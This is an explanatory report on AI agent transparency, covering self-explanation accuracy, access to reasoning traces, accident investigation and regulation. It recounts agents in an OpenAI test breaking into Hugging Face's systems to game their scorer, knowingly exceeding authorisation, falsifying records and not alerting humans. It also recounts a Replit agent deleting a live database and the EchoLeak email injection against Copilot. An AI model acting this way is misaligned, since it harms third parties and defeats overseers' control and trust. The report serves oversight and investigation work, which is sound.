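For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.1% with them. That improvement of about 9.6 points is 35% of the 27.5 points possible. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%.

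So the explanations are informative, but predictors that had them still got 18% to 30% of cases wrong, depending on the model. Some of that error comes from models answering the same question differently on different runs, which no explanation could fix. More worryingly, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it broke that principle by swerving into the men.

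Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision (Gemini instead of Claude, for example). The models' own explanations produced a larger gain in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The other models' explanations therefore provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

These predictors worked out the "what if" answer themselves from an explanation of an earlier decision. At level 4, the user asks the agent directly, which seems to work much less well. *Strangers to Themselves* compares twelve models' forecasts of their own behaviour with what they actually did, such as how often they dropped a correct answer when a user objected. When the models saw only a description of the situation, the correlation between forecast and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect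 one. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But asking the same models what "capable AI agents in general" would do gave 0.28, so asking about themselves produced no better forecasts. The models also described themselves more favourably, putting their own rate of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for agents in general.

The two studies disagree about whether models have any special knowledge of themselves, and so do other researchers. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. Critics replied that a model predicts any similar model well, and that it is most similar to itself. The advantage is small even in the favourable study, so the dispute matters less to users.

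### An agent that would ask before deleting files

Suppose a user asks the agent on her computer what it would do if the disk filled up during a job. It answers that it would list the files it wanted to delete and ask her first.

The agent may behave differently when the disk really does fill up. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give four reasons why an answer about a hypothetical may not carry over to a working agent:

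- **Inputs:** the question puts the important fact in one sentence, while a working agent has to notice it among emails, files and error messages.
- **Actions:** the agent can combine small steps that each look harmless.
- **Interaction:** it reacts to what happened in earlier steps, including its own mistakes.
- **Processing:** the scaffold adds memory and prompts for planning that the model lacks when it answers a question in a chat.

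They also cite experiments in which models usually refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out as agents. They call this evidence preliminary. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes models that can predict an opponent's next move in a game but fail to adapt their own play.

Fortunately, a tester can find out by running the case. She makes a disposable copy of the computer, fills the disk and starts the agent 50 times in each of four situations (the figures are invented):

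| Situation | Runs in which the agent asked first |
|---|---|
| Freeing up space is the whole task | 50 of 50 |
| The disk fills up halfway through a long video-editing job | 41 of 50 |
| The same, and the user has written "don't interrupt me" | 17 of 50 |
| The agent can run a clean-up script that deletes files by itself | 6 of 50 |

The agent's answer is true of the first situation and mostly false of the last two. The tester established this from the agent's behaviour alone, without access to the model's trace or weights. Even 50 out of 50 doesn't mean "always", because after n runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n (with 95% confidence), which is 6% here. She would need about 300 runs without a failure to lower that limit to 1%.

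Suppose the agent has deleted a file called thesis_old.docx and explains that the file was a duplicate. The tester can rerun the job with and without the other copy. If the agent deletes the file either way, the explanation is probably wrong. If it deletes the file only when there is another copy, the word "old" in the name may still have mattered too, and she has to think of each rival reason herself and test it. The original deletion also happened only once, so she doesn't know whether the agent acted for the same reasons then as in her reruns.

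Some "what if" questions are also hard to test. It would be unsafe to cut a hospital's power to see what its scheduling agent does, and an agent may behave better in a simulation if it recognises it as one. The agent's forecast must also be specific enough to be proved wrong, unlike "I would be careful", which fits almost anything the agent might do.

### What users see

In late 2026, users who doubt an agent's answer can't compare it with the trace in the main commercial products.

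Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw reasoning trace. Recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return no reasoning text by default. An app's developer can turn on a summary, which a different model writes. Anthropic says it summarises the reasoning to prevent misuse, and leaves out the summary by default mainly so that the answer starts to appear sooner. McCanna, in *the text in claude codes extended thinking*, describes looking for the reasoning in the session logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and finding a 600-character encrypted signature but no reasoning text.

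That signature contains the full reasoning, and Anthropic's servers can decrypt it to rebuild the model's prompt later in the conversation. So when the user asks "why?", the model may have access to its earlier trace even though the user doesn't. Asking for the trace may not work, because several Claude models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in an answer. An agent could therefore have a "why" function and still refuse to share its trace, which would be the most useful answer.

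OpenAI also offers summaries instead of raw traces. Its documentation, quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, describes them as useful for debugging and for understanding the model's reasoning. Their level of detail depends on the product. In another thread, *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a user describes giving the coding agent Codex a coin-weighing puzzle in July 2026 and receiving only headings, such as "Analyzing second weighing outcomes for 12-coin puzzle". The paid interface for developers returned whole paragraphs for the same puzzle.

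Google lets app developers turn on "thought summaries" for Gemini, which it describes as synthesised versions of the raw thoughts. By contrast, anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its trace. Ronacher, a software developer, finds these traces long and confusing, and thinks this is probably a good reason to keep them separate from what users normally see.

### Explanations and overconfidence

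In *Transparency in Generative AI Systems*, a Google-funded guide for managers, Smith and Luka (2026) include reasoning traces among the signals that can help users decide whether to trust an output. They also warn that people who don't understand a system's limits may trust it too much. In their team's survey of 400 users, developers and policymakers, 73% chose accuracy as their main transparency need, and the features users valued most included sources and confidence indicators. These preferences don't show whether seeing an agent's reasoning helps people judge when to trust it.

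There is limited evidence that an agent's explanations of itself can mislead users. Winfield and colleagues suggest that the over-confidence they worried about may add to automation bias, the tendency to assume that an automated system is right, but the study they cite is older than today's agents. Explanations also misled all five of Mayne and colleagues' predictors, though those predictors were models rather than people.

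A developer could settle the question for a particular agent by showing users some of its correct and incorrect actions, with and without explanations. Suppose users approve 80% of the correct actions and 40% of the incorrect ones without explanations, and 90% and 65% with them. The users who see explanations feel better informed and approve more correct actions, but the gap between the two approval rates has shrunk from 40 points to 25. If approving an incorrect action can delete someone's files, users were safer without the explanations.

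### A score for levels 3 and 4

An assessor could score level 4 by comparing the agent's forecasts with its behaviour. In the disk example, the agent in effect forecast that it would ask first 100% of the time in all four situations. It actually asked first 100%, 82%, 34% and 12% of the time, so its average error was 43 percentage points.

The score also needs a baseline, as in *Strangers to Themselves*. Suppose the tester asks the same model what a capable AI agent in general would do, and it forecasts 95%, 80%, 60% and 40%. The average error is about 15 points, so the user would have learned more from this general forecast than from the agent's forecast about itself. The assessor should also report how well the forecasts rank the situations from safest to riskiest. An agent that answers "I would ask first" in every situation gets no credit on that measure, however often it does ask.

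*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against drawing conclusions from single runs, because the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same prompt. The tester should also ask for the forecast in a separate session. If the agent's promise to ask first stays in its prompt, the agent may keep the promise only because it has just read it.

For level 3, the assessor could use Mayne and colleagues' gain and the share of explanations that mislead every reader. Their main tests used yes-or-no decisions, but many of an agent's important choices, such as whether to ask before acting, take that form. Since an explanation can help with prediction and still be wrong about the cause, the assessor should add cases with a planted reason, like those of Hao and colleagues, and report how often the agent discloses it. A buyer would then learn far more from an entry such as "gain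 30%, misleading 7%, planted reasons disclosed 35%" than from "level 3: met".

A developer could also improve the level 4 answers by letting the agent look up its own test results, which wouldn't require the model to get better at introspection. *Strangers to Themselves* suggests a similar approach, and reports that a separate model that was given a model's behavioural record predicted that model's behaviour better than the model itself did. If a user asked what the agent does when the disk is full, it could then answer that it checked with the user first in 41 of 50 tests during long jobs, but in only 17 of 50 when the user had told it not to interrupt.

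## Whether investigators can reconstruct an agent accident

A tester can fill a disk 50 times to see what an agent does, but an accident investigator has only one past event and must work from whatever records it left. In aviation, the main record is the flight data recorder. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), it typically holds the latest 17 to 25 hours of data, while the equivalent device in a car may hold as little as 30 seconds. Both overwrite their oldest data, which does little harm because people notice a crash at once.

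In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed fitting robots with a similar recorder for sensor data and the robot's internal status. They argued that investigators would need it to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without one. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argued that if the recorder stored each internal state of the robot's ethical reasoning in the moments before an accident, an investigator could discover exactly why the robot decided wrongly. This is plausible for a robot that reasons by explicit rules, but not for a language model.

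Even for robots, the box provides only part of the evidence. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident staged with volunteers, one of whom wore a robotic frame on the upper body. Other volunteers played the investigators, who interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, then compared the testimony with the data from the box to work out what had happened, why, and how to stop it happening again. Agent accidents often have no witnesses, as when the shop's agent emptied the database, so investigators have to rely more on the records.

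### What an agent's record has to hold

Ezell and colleagues link each kind of record to the causes it can help identify. The table applies their scheme to the shop's accident.

| Record | Causes it bears on | What it could show at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, scaffold logs, documentation and change logs | System factors | Whether the scaffold cut the settings file short, and whether an update had introduced that fault |
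| User's prompt, material from tools, and the tools' permissions and state | Contextual factors | What the programmer asked for, and what the password allowed |
| Reasoning traces, actions and times | All three kinds | What the agent wrote and did after it received the file |
| Model version, settings and access to the system | All three kinds | Whether the agent does the same thing again |

Only the last two rows help with cognitive errors, which Ezell and colleagues divide into four types. At the shop, the model may have overlooked the line that named the live database (observation). It may have considered the line but misinterpreted it (understanding). It may have recognised the risk and cleared the database anyway (decision-making), or set out to clear one table and written a command that cleared them all (action execution). The researchers use these labels for flaws in an agent's behaviour,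 without assuming it has a human-like mind. Different types of error may need different repairs. A clearer database name might prevent a misunderstanding, while an agent that knowingly takes the risk needs a scaffold that stops it.

Ezell and colleagues also separate what belongs in an incident report from what developers should keep in case an investigator asks for it. The report can contain redacted logs, the exact version of the system and a basic description of the tools. Developers should keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, and details such as the state of each tool before, during and after the accident. Some of this never appears in an ordinary log. For example, a browser agent's log may consist of screenshots, which wouldn't show that the user had agreed to a website's data policy in an earlier session.

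In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on input from 23 experts and concluded that investigating an attack on an agent also requires records of what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, and on whose behalf it made each tool call. An agent may act with its owner's permissions, under its own identity, or on a task passed on by another agent. The paper also distinguishes the autonomy that designers intended from the autonomy the agent had in practice. If the shop's scaffold was supposed to ask for approval but someone had switched that off, the design documents alone would mislead the investigator.

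The records should also cover the people around the agent. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists design changes after deployment, documented safeguards and the procedures staff use to approve or escalate decisions. These records could show who switched off the approval step and whether anyone objected.

### What public reports leave out

EchoLeak, a security flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how little outsiders can determine without such records. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, even if the user clicked nothing in it. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it.

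Using only public information, Ezell and colleagues could identify a possible cause of each kind but could not confirm any of them. Copilot's scaffold had failed to filter out the malicious input and the harmful output, but its design was not public. The email was the contextual factor, but little was known about which wordings would work. The model may have mistaken the hidden instructions for a trusted request, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Investigators would need the logs and reasoning traces to tell these two errors apart, and the change log for Microsoft's fix to judge whether it dealt with the cause.

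The same gaps appear across many cases. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidate incidents, which left 487 records after they merged duplicates. In one that closely resembles the shop's accident, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze in July 2025, although users had repeatedly told it not to change anything.

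In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of these (24%) involved harm to a real party. The other 255 include demonstrations by researchers. EchoLeak is among the 255 because nobody documented harm to a customer. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against reading the 24% as a failure rate. Public sources also covered two subjects too poorly for them to analyze, though an investigator at the shop would ask about both early on: how much privilege the agents' tools had, and whether safeguards had worked.

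### Replaying the accident

An investigator with good records can try to rerun the accident. For a simple robot, she could feed the recorded sensor readings into the same program and expect the same decision, but an agent may act differently when rerun.

The provider may have replaced the model since the accident. Even the same model usually chooses each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different text and actions. A website the agent visited may also have new prices or wording, and the shop has since restored its database. To limit these differences, Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the exact model version, the setting that controls randomness and the number that seeds it.

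A long task is also harder to replay exactly. If each of 40 steps has a 95% chance of matching the original, the whole sequence matches only about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰). Investigators will usually do better to start from the prompt the model received just before the harmful action, which requires a log of the complete prompt, including everything the tools had returned by then.

She can then count how often the action recurs. If the shop's agent empties the database in 180 of 200 replays, the prompt was enough to make this likely. If it never does so in 50 replays, she can't dismiss a rare error, because an action with a 1 in 200 chance of occurring in each replay would be absent from all 50 about 78% of the time.

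Replaying one agent may reveal nothing when several agents caused the accident together. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that harm can come from how components interact even when each one works as expected. An investigator would then have to reconstruct the messages between the agents in the right order, possibly from machines whose clocks are not synchronized.

### How long the logs last

Unlike a plane crash, an agent's mistake can go unnoticed for weeks. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. By the time someone complains, the provider may have deleted the relevant logs.

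According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic in May 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a policy violation. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have none of this data kept unless the law required it. Suppose the shop's agent misreads the refund policy on 1 March, saves its mistake as a note, and relies on that note until a customer complains on 10 April. With a 30-day limit, the provider's logs would then contain many wrong refunds but not the misreading that caused them. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even the six-month minimum retention period that EU law sets for some systems may be too short when an attacker corrupts an agent gradually.

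The shop could keep its own copy of the scaffold's log for as long as it liked. But that copy would usually omit the raw reasoning trace or include it only in encrypted form, so an investigator would still need the provider's help to read the trace, which bears most directly on the agent's reasons.

Keeping all logs forever would put private data at risk for longer, and replacing names with codes doesn't reliably hide whose data it is. Ezell and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. Developers could also keep logs for longer when an agent handles money or has access to a user's accounts, where accidents are more likely or more serious. For the refund agent, the period should at least exceed the time customers usually take to notice a wrong payment.

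### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident led to the most detailed public test of whether outsiders can reconstruct an agent accident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

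For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 took part in the attack. The investigators received a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each from a single agent's run, with raw reasoning traces. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

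The evidence improved between visits. At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This search could easily miss agents that had used the board but stayed out of the attack. After the investigators raised this kind of limitation, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. The fuller data corrected at least one basic misunderstanding. The investigators had thought a recurring term referred to a phase of a project, and they learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

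To check how complete the final set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts lacked a small part of the run, so the investigators had a record of only a little over 90% of that activity. They couldn't estimate as precisely how much the agents had communicated elsewhere, though it appeared to be a small share.

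Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days, because many were millions of tokens long. If the average was three million, which is only a guess, the set contained about three billion words, and one person reading at normal speed would need roughly a hundred working years. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

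These helpers made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. For example, one analysis didn't make clear that an agent was being deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The investigators checked what they could by hand but acknowledge that other errors probably remain. They also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them, a particular concern because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model.

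### What the traces showed about motive

The traces suggest that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test's automatic scorer worked. Their actions alone could be read as an attempt to steal the test's answers, which is how The Decoder's early account describes their goal.

The test designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the required way. Agents given these targets looked for a way to cheat. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained an answer, and they hoped to find information about this check on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had not set up such a check. Within hours, the agents found a way to produce answers that would have earned full marks, yet they kept looking for ways around the check they expected. Their continued search makes their stated belief more credible.

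An analysis agent sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Its best guess was that the scorer was the main motive for about 60 and solutions or other runs for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully and considered those two motives hard to separate, so the ranking is uncertain.

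The traces also showed that many agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but such concerns rarely stopped the others. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. An investigator with only the commands could not have told whether an agent knew about a limit and ignored it or never noticed it.

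Traces can leave out what drove an action, so the stated motives are good leads rather than established causes. Investigators would usually next rerun the agents with one factor changed, such as by telling them truthfully how the scorer worked. But OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind about 95% of the agents. The investigators couldn't query it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

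In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the investigators found strong candidates for a contextual factor (impossible tasks) and a cognitive error (the false belief about scoring). They learned much less about system factors. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took instructions from one another so readily, but the investigation's scope did not cover whether it did.

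### The evidence on the investigators' scale

An assessor who applied the IEEE levels to the evidence that METR received would get an odd result:

| Level | Requirement | What the investigators had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the events | Transcripts of about 1,300 runs, most with small gaps |
| 2 | A log of inputs, commands and outputs, with dates and times | The contents, but only approximate times for the start and end of each run |
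| 3 | Level 2 in an open or industry format, with high-level decisions | Decisions, in traces and messages, but no mention of a standard format |
| 4 | Level 3, plus the reasons for decisions | Raw traces, without tests of whether they were informative |
| 5 | Level 4, plus tools for visualising the log | Charts and search methods that the investigators developed themselves |

The missing times alone would keep this evidence at level 1, because each level requires the ones below it. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the time of every action within the limits on time and computing power. The investigators instead estimated the times and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. OpenAI's own records may therefore have been closer to level 2 than the copies it handed over.

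A grade of 1 would be correct under the rules but would understate what the investigators could learn, because they had far more material on the agents' reasons than a robot's level 3 log would contain. An assessor could avoid this by listing each property separately, as the standard already does for users. The entry might read "recording: present; exact times: absent; reasoning traces: present, untested".

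The traces' "untested" status would be hard to change now. Investigators could accept the traces as the model's reasons only if someone had measured how informative its traces were on this type of task. Unless OpenAI did so before the incident, it would have to reactivate the model to do it now. Restricting a model that has just taken part in a break-in is a sensible precaution, but a developer could still let investigators run it in a sealed environment.

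### Records that an agent cannot change

METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained some falsified records. All the cases it found were small and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. The investigators' levels specify what a log contains, its format and the tools for reading it, but none of them requires that the system under investigation be unable to change the log.

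This omission was less serious for the robots that the working group mostly had in mind, since a robot such as a vacuum cleaner doesn't edit its own log. In their draft standard for social robots, Winfield and colleagues do ask for a recorder that stores data securely. For agents, Pustozerova and colleagues want the full context stored in a tamper-proof form. They warn that an agent may manipulate logs if someone has programmed it to do so or has compromised it.

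A common safeguard is to keep the log on a separate machine and chain its entries together. Each entry gets a digital fingerprint, calculated from its own contents and the previous fingerprint:

fingerprintₙ = H(fingerprintₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

H is a function for which nobody can practically find two different inputs that give the same result. If someone later changes entry 12, its fingerprint and all later ones will no longer match the originals. An investigator who has a trusted copy of the final fingerprint can therefore detect the change. But the chain does not show whether an entry was already false when it was added.

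For that, she needs a second record from a source the agent doesn't control. In the July incident, the victim, Hugging Face, had one. Its analysis identified roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder, and METR relied on timelines from both companies for some technical details. The shop could compare the scaffold's log with the database's record of the commands it received. If both show the deletion at the same second, the investigator has good reason to believe it happened then.

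### Tools for a billion words

Level 5 requires tools that help investigators visualise a log. It should also require evidence of how accurate those tools are, because errors in an AI-written summary of a thousand transcripts can go unnoticed, whereas a plot of a robot's route is easy to check against the floor plan.

A developer could plant known events in a copy of old logs and count how many the tool finds. If it finds 46 of 50 planted deletions, it probably misses some real ones too. The test should also include harmless events that look suspicious, because a tool that flags every command would find all 50. Repeating the search with a model from another developer would be sensible, although both models can miss the same events.

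A person would still have to read the original text around the most important findings. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its helpers' errors, but it also thinks it could not have done the work in the time available without those helpers.

### Getting through the door

A perfect log is useless to an investigator who isn't allowed to see it, and no IEEE level gives her a right to do so. METR had access because OpenAI invited it. The day before they agreed on terms, METR had published its view of what a thorough investigation would need, which The Decoder summarises. The two lists differ considerably:

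| What METR wanted for a thorough investigation | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, as the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
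| Weeks or months | Six days on the premises |

METR had also said that narrower investigations could establish basic facts sooner, and this one did. But OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven agreed questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed, and OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators were not to assess whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, what worse things the agents might have done, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes would help. A later break-in by agents into OpenAI's own systems was also out of scope.

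OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted over 100 passages from the raw traces, but OpenAI let METR publish only 30, so METR paraphrased others. METR states that every other redaction important to its conclusions is noted in the report. One of these concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, which someone looking for system factors would particularly want to know.

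Critics called the team far too small and objected that it had to rely on a model involved in the attack. Some argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, since OpenAI could edit it and decline to invite the same people next time. They want investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. Others replied that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when the first data proved insufficient.

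METR partly concedes the point about incentives. It was aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and says this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The limits on scope probably did more damage than the redactions, because investigators can tell readers that a passage is missing but can't report a cause they weren't allowed to look for.

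AISI and Anthropic have published accounts of incidents in their own cybersecurity tests. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems in Anthropic's case, as in OpenAI's. An organisation that investigates itself can start immediately, without negotiating for access to logs, but it also has an interest in what it finds. AISI tests models that other organisations developed, so although it can examine its own test set-up and the agents' behaviour, it would presumably need the developer's help to trace that behaviour to training.

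METR wants independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. Even the Hugging Face investigation didn't include such a review of OpenAI's own findings. OpenAI wrote a separate report, partly informed by METR's work, but METR did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

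## What certifiers, regulators and courts could check

METR could examine the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI gave it access. Regulators and courts can sometimes require access, and a certifier can refuse to certify without it. But access only helps with claims that someone knows how to check. A developer who wants a high transparency level for an agent will probably also make claims that nobody knows how to check yet.

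### What a check can establish

The table sorts some common claims by what an examiner would need in order to check them.

| Claim | Checkable? | How | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent answers "why" questions | From outside | Ask it | Whether the answers are true |
| The agent asks before it deletes files | From outside | Run it many times on a disposable copy | Rare failures, and better behaviour during tests |
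| A log exists and covers the customer's own systems | From outside | Compare it with those systems' records | Everything the agent did elsewhere |
| The whole log is complete | Only with access | Read the scaffold's code, plant known events and compare the provider's records | Events that no component recorded |
| The displayed trace is the raw one | Only with access | Capture the model's output on the provider's servers | Whether other sessions get the same treatment |
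| A monitor was running | Only with access | Read the monitor's records and plant test sessions | Misbehaviour unlike the tests |
| Traces usually include what drove the action, for this type of task | Only with access | Plant factors and alter steps | Factors that nobody thought to plant |
| Nobody trained the model on the content of its traces | Not with present methods | Training records can disprove it | Hidden runs and indirect pressure |
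| This trace gives the true reasons for this action | Not with present methods | Replays can count for or against it | Whether the same reasons applied on the day |

The shop's owner can check a lot without anyone's permission, using only her own records. If her database server recorded 1,412 commands from the agent last week and the scaffold's log contains 1,409, the log is incomplete. Even if the numbers matched, she wouldn't know whether the log had missed a message to an outside service or to another agent.

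An outsider can also sometimes disprove the claim that a displayed trace is raw, but can't confirm it. If the provider charges for 6,000 reasoning tokens and displays 400 words, the text can't be the whole trace. But a text of the right length could still be a rewritten version. As a partial remedy, the provider could calculate a digital fingerprint of each raw trace as the model writes it and send the fingerprint to the customer. She couldn't read the trace from the fingerprint, but in a later court case she could check that the trace the provider handed over was the one it had fingerprinted on the day of the accident.

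An examiner could check a claim that a monitor was running by planting sessions that the monitor should review. OpenAI says that its monitor covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, usually reviewing sessions about 30 minutes after they end, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*, which reports on an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI. To support that figure, the examiner would need roughly 3,000 planted sessions without a miss, by the same 3 ÷ n rule as in the disk tests, and would also have to ask which traffic the percentage leaves out. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's statement that its trace monitor would probably have caught the Hugging Face attack if it had been running.

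An agent that submits code usually attaches its own explanation, and the Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that human reviewers tend to accept the intentions stated there. A record that a person approved the change therefore doesn't show that the person judged it independently. The researchers propose that developers publish summary figures about controls such as human review and give the complete data to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute.

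Training is harder to check than any of this. Davies and Bearman rate how well outsiders could verify each disclosure, and they give training pressure on traces 1 out of 5, their lowest score. An auditor with the training records might find that the developer had penalised certain words in traces, disproving a claim that it hadn't. But if she finds nothing, there could still be a training run she doesn't know about. The pressure could also be indirect, for instance if the model learned from text by an earlier model whose traces the developer had shaped. Even OpenAI, with all its own records, is only fairly confident on this point about Astra.

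### The law in December 2026

IEEE's five groups don't include regulators, who do a certifier's job when they examine a system before or during use, and an investigator's job after an accident. The main laws relevant to agents are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The EU also has a Code of Practice that developers of general-purpose models can sign to help show that they comply with the Act.

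| Provision | Position in early December 2026 | Group it mainly serves | Does it reach reasoning traces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6): automatic logs | Start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Investigators | No mention of them |
| AI Act, Article 73: incidents with high-risk systems | Applies, but most high-risk rules don't yet | Investigators | No mention of them |
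| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c): incidents with the most powerful models | Applies | Investigators | Only if they count as "relevant information" |
| AI Act, Articles 75 and 75a: inspections and orders | In force since 27 July 2026 | Certifiers and investigators | An order could cover them |
| AI Act, Article 92: evaluations of models | Detailed rules in force since 10 August 2026 | Certifiers | Very probably |
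| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Certifiers and investigators | Yes, for outside evaluators |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Investigators and the public | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Investigators and the public | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted | Certifiers, through yearly audits | Probably only if the company's own policies do |

### Logs and incidents under the AI Act

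Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) seem written for accident investigators. High-risk systems must log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the articles prescribe no fields for tool calls, writes to memory or delegation between agents. The articles don't prescribe a field for reasoning traces either, so a company could presumably comply with a log that omits them. Such a log would roughly meet IEEE's level 2 for investigators if it recorded the right times.

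These duties haven't started. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use (Annex III of the Act), and to 2 August 2028 for those that fall under product safety law (Annex I). Legislators postponed them partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were delayed.

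Even then, many agents will fall outside the rules. A system already on the market will be covered only if its design changes significantly after the starting date, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Coverage of many agents will therefore depend on whether putting a new model in an old scaffold counts as a significant change. It should, because a new model can greatly alter both the agent's behaviour and its traces. The shop's coding agent would also almost certainly not count as high-risk, whereas an agent that ranks job applicants would.

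Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. They have 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents, as Sidhu and colleagues set out. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the duty presumably covers few systems for now.

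Under Article 55(1)(c), developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* identifies the definition of a serious incident as the weak point. Lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems before they added rules on models. It covers serious harm to property, which appears to mean physical objects, so an agent could break into a company's servers without the break-in counting as a serious incident.

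The Commission's guidelines extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches, and so does the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. Neither document binds a court. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but it did not report an incident in May. In that incident, its agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a software library, and some of them tried to steal users' passwords. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI didn't report it. It wants the Commission to state clearly that the duty covers attacks *by* a model, and near misses that reveal a materially higher risk.

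A regulator would learn from an incident report that something happened, but it needs powers of its own to find out why. European law is much stronger on these powers.

### What European officials can demand

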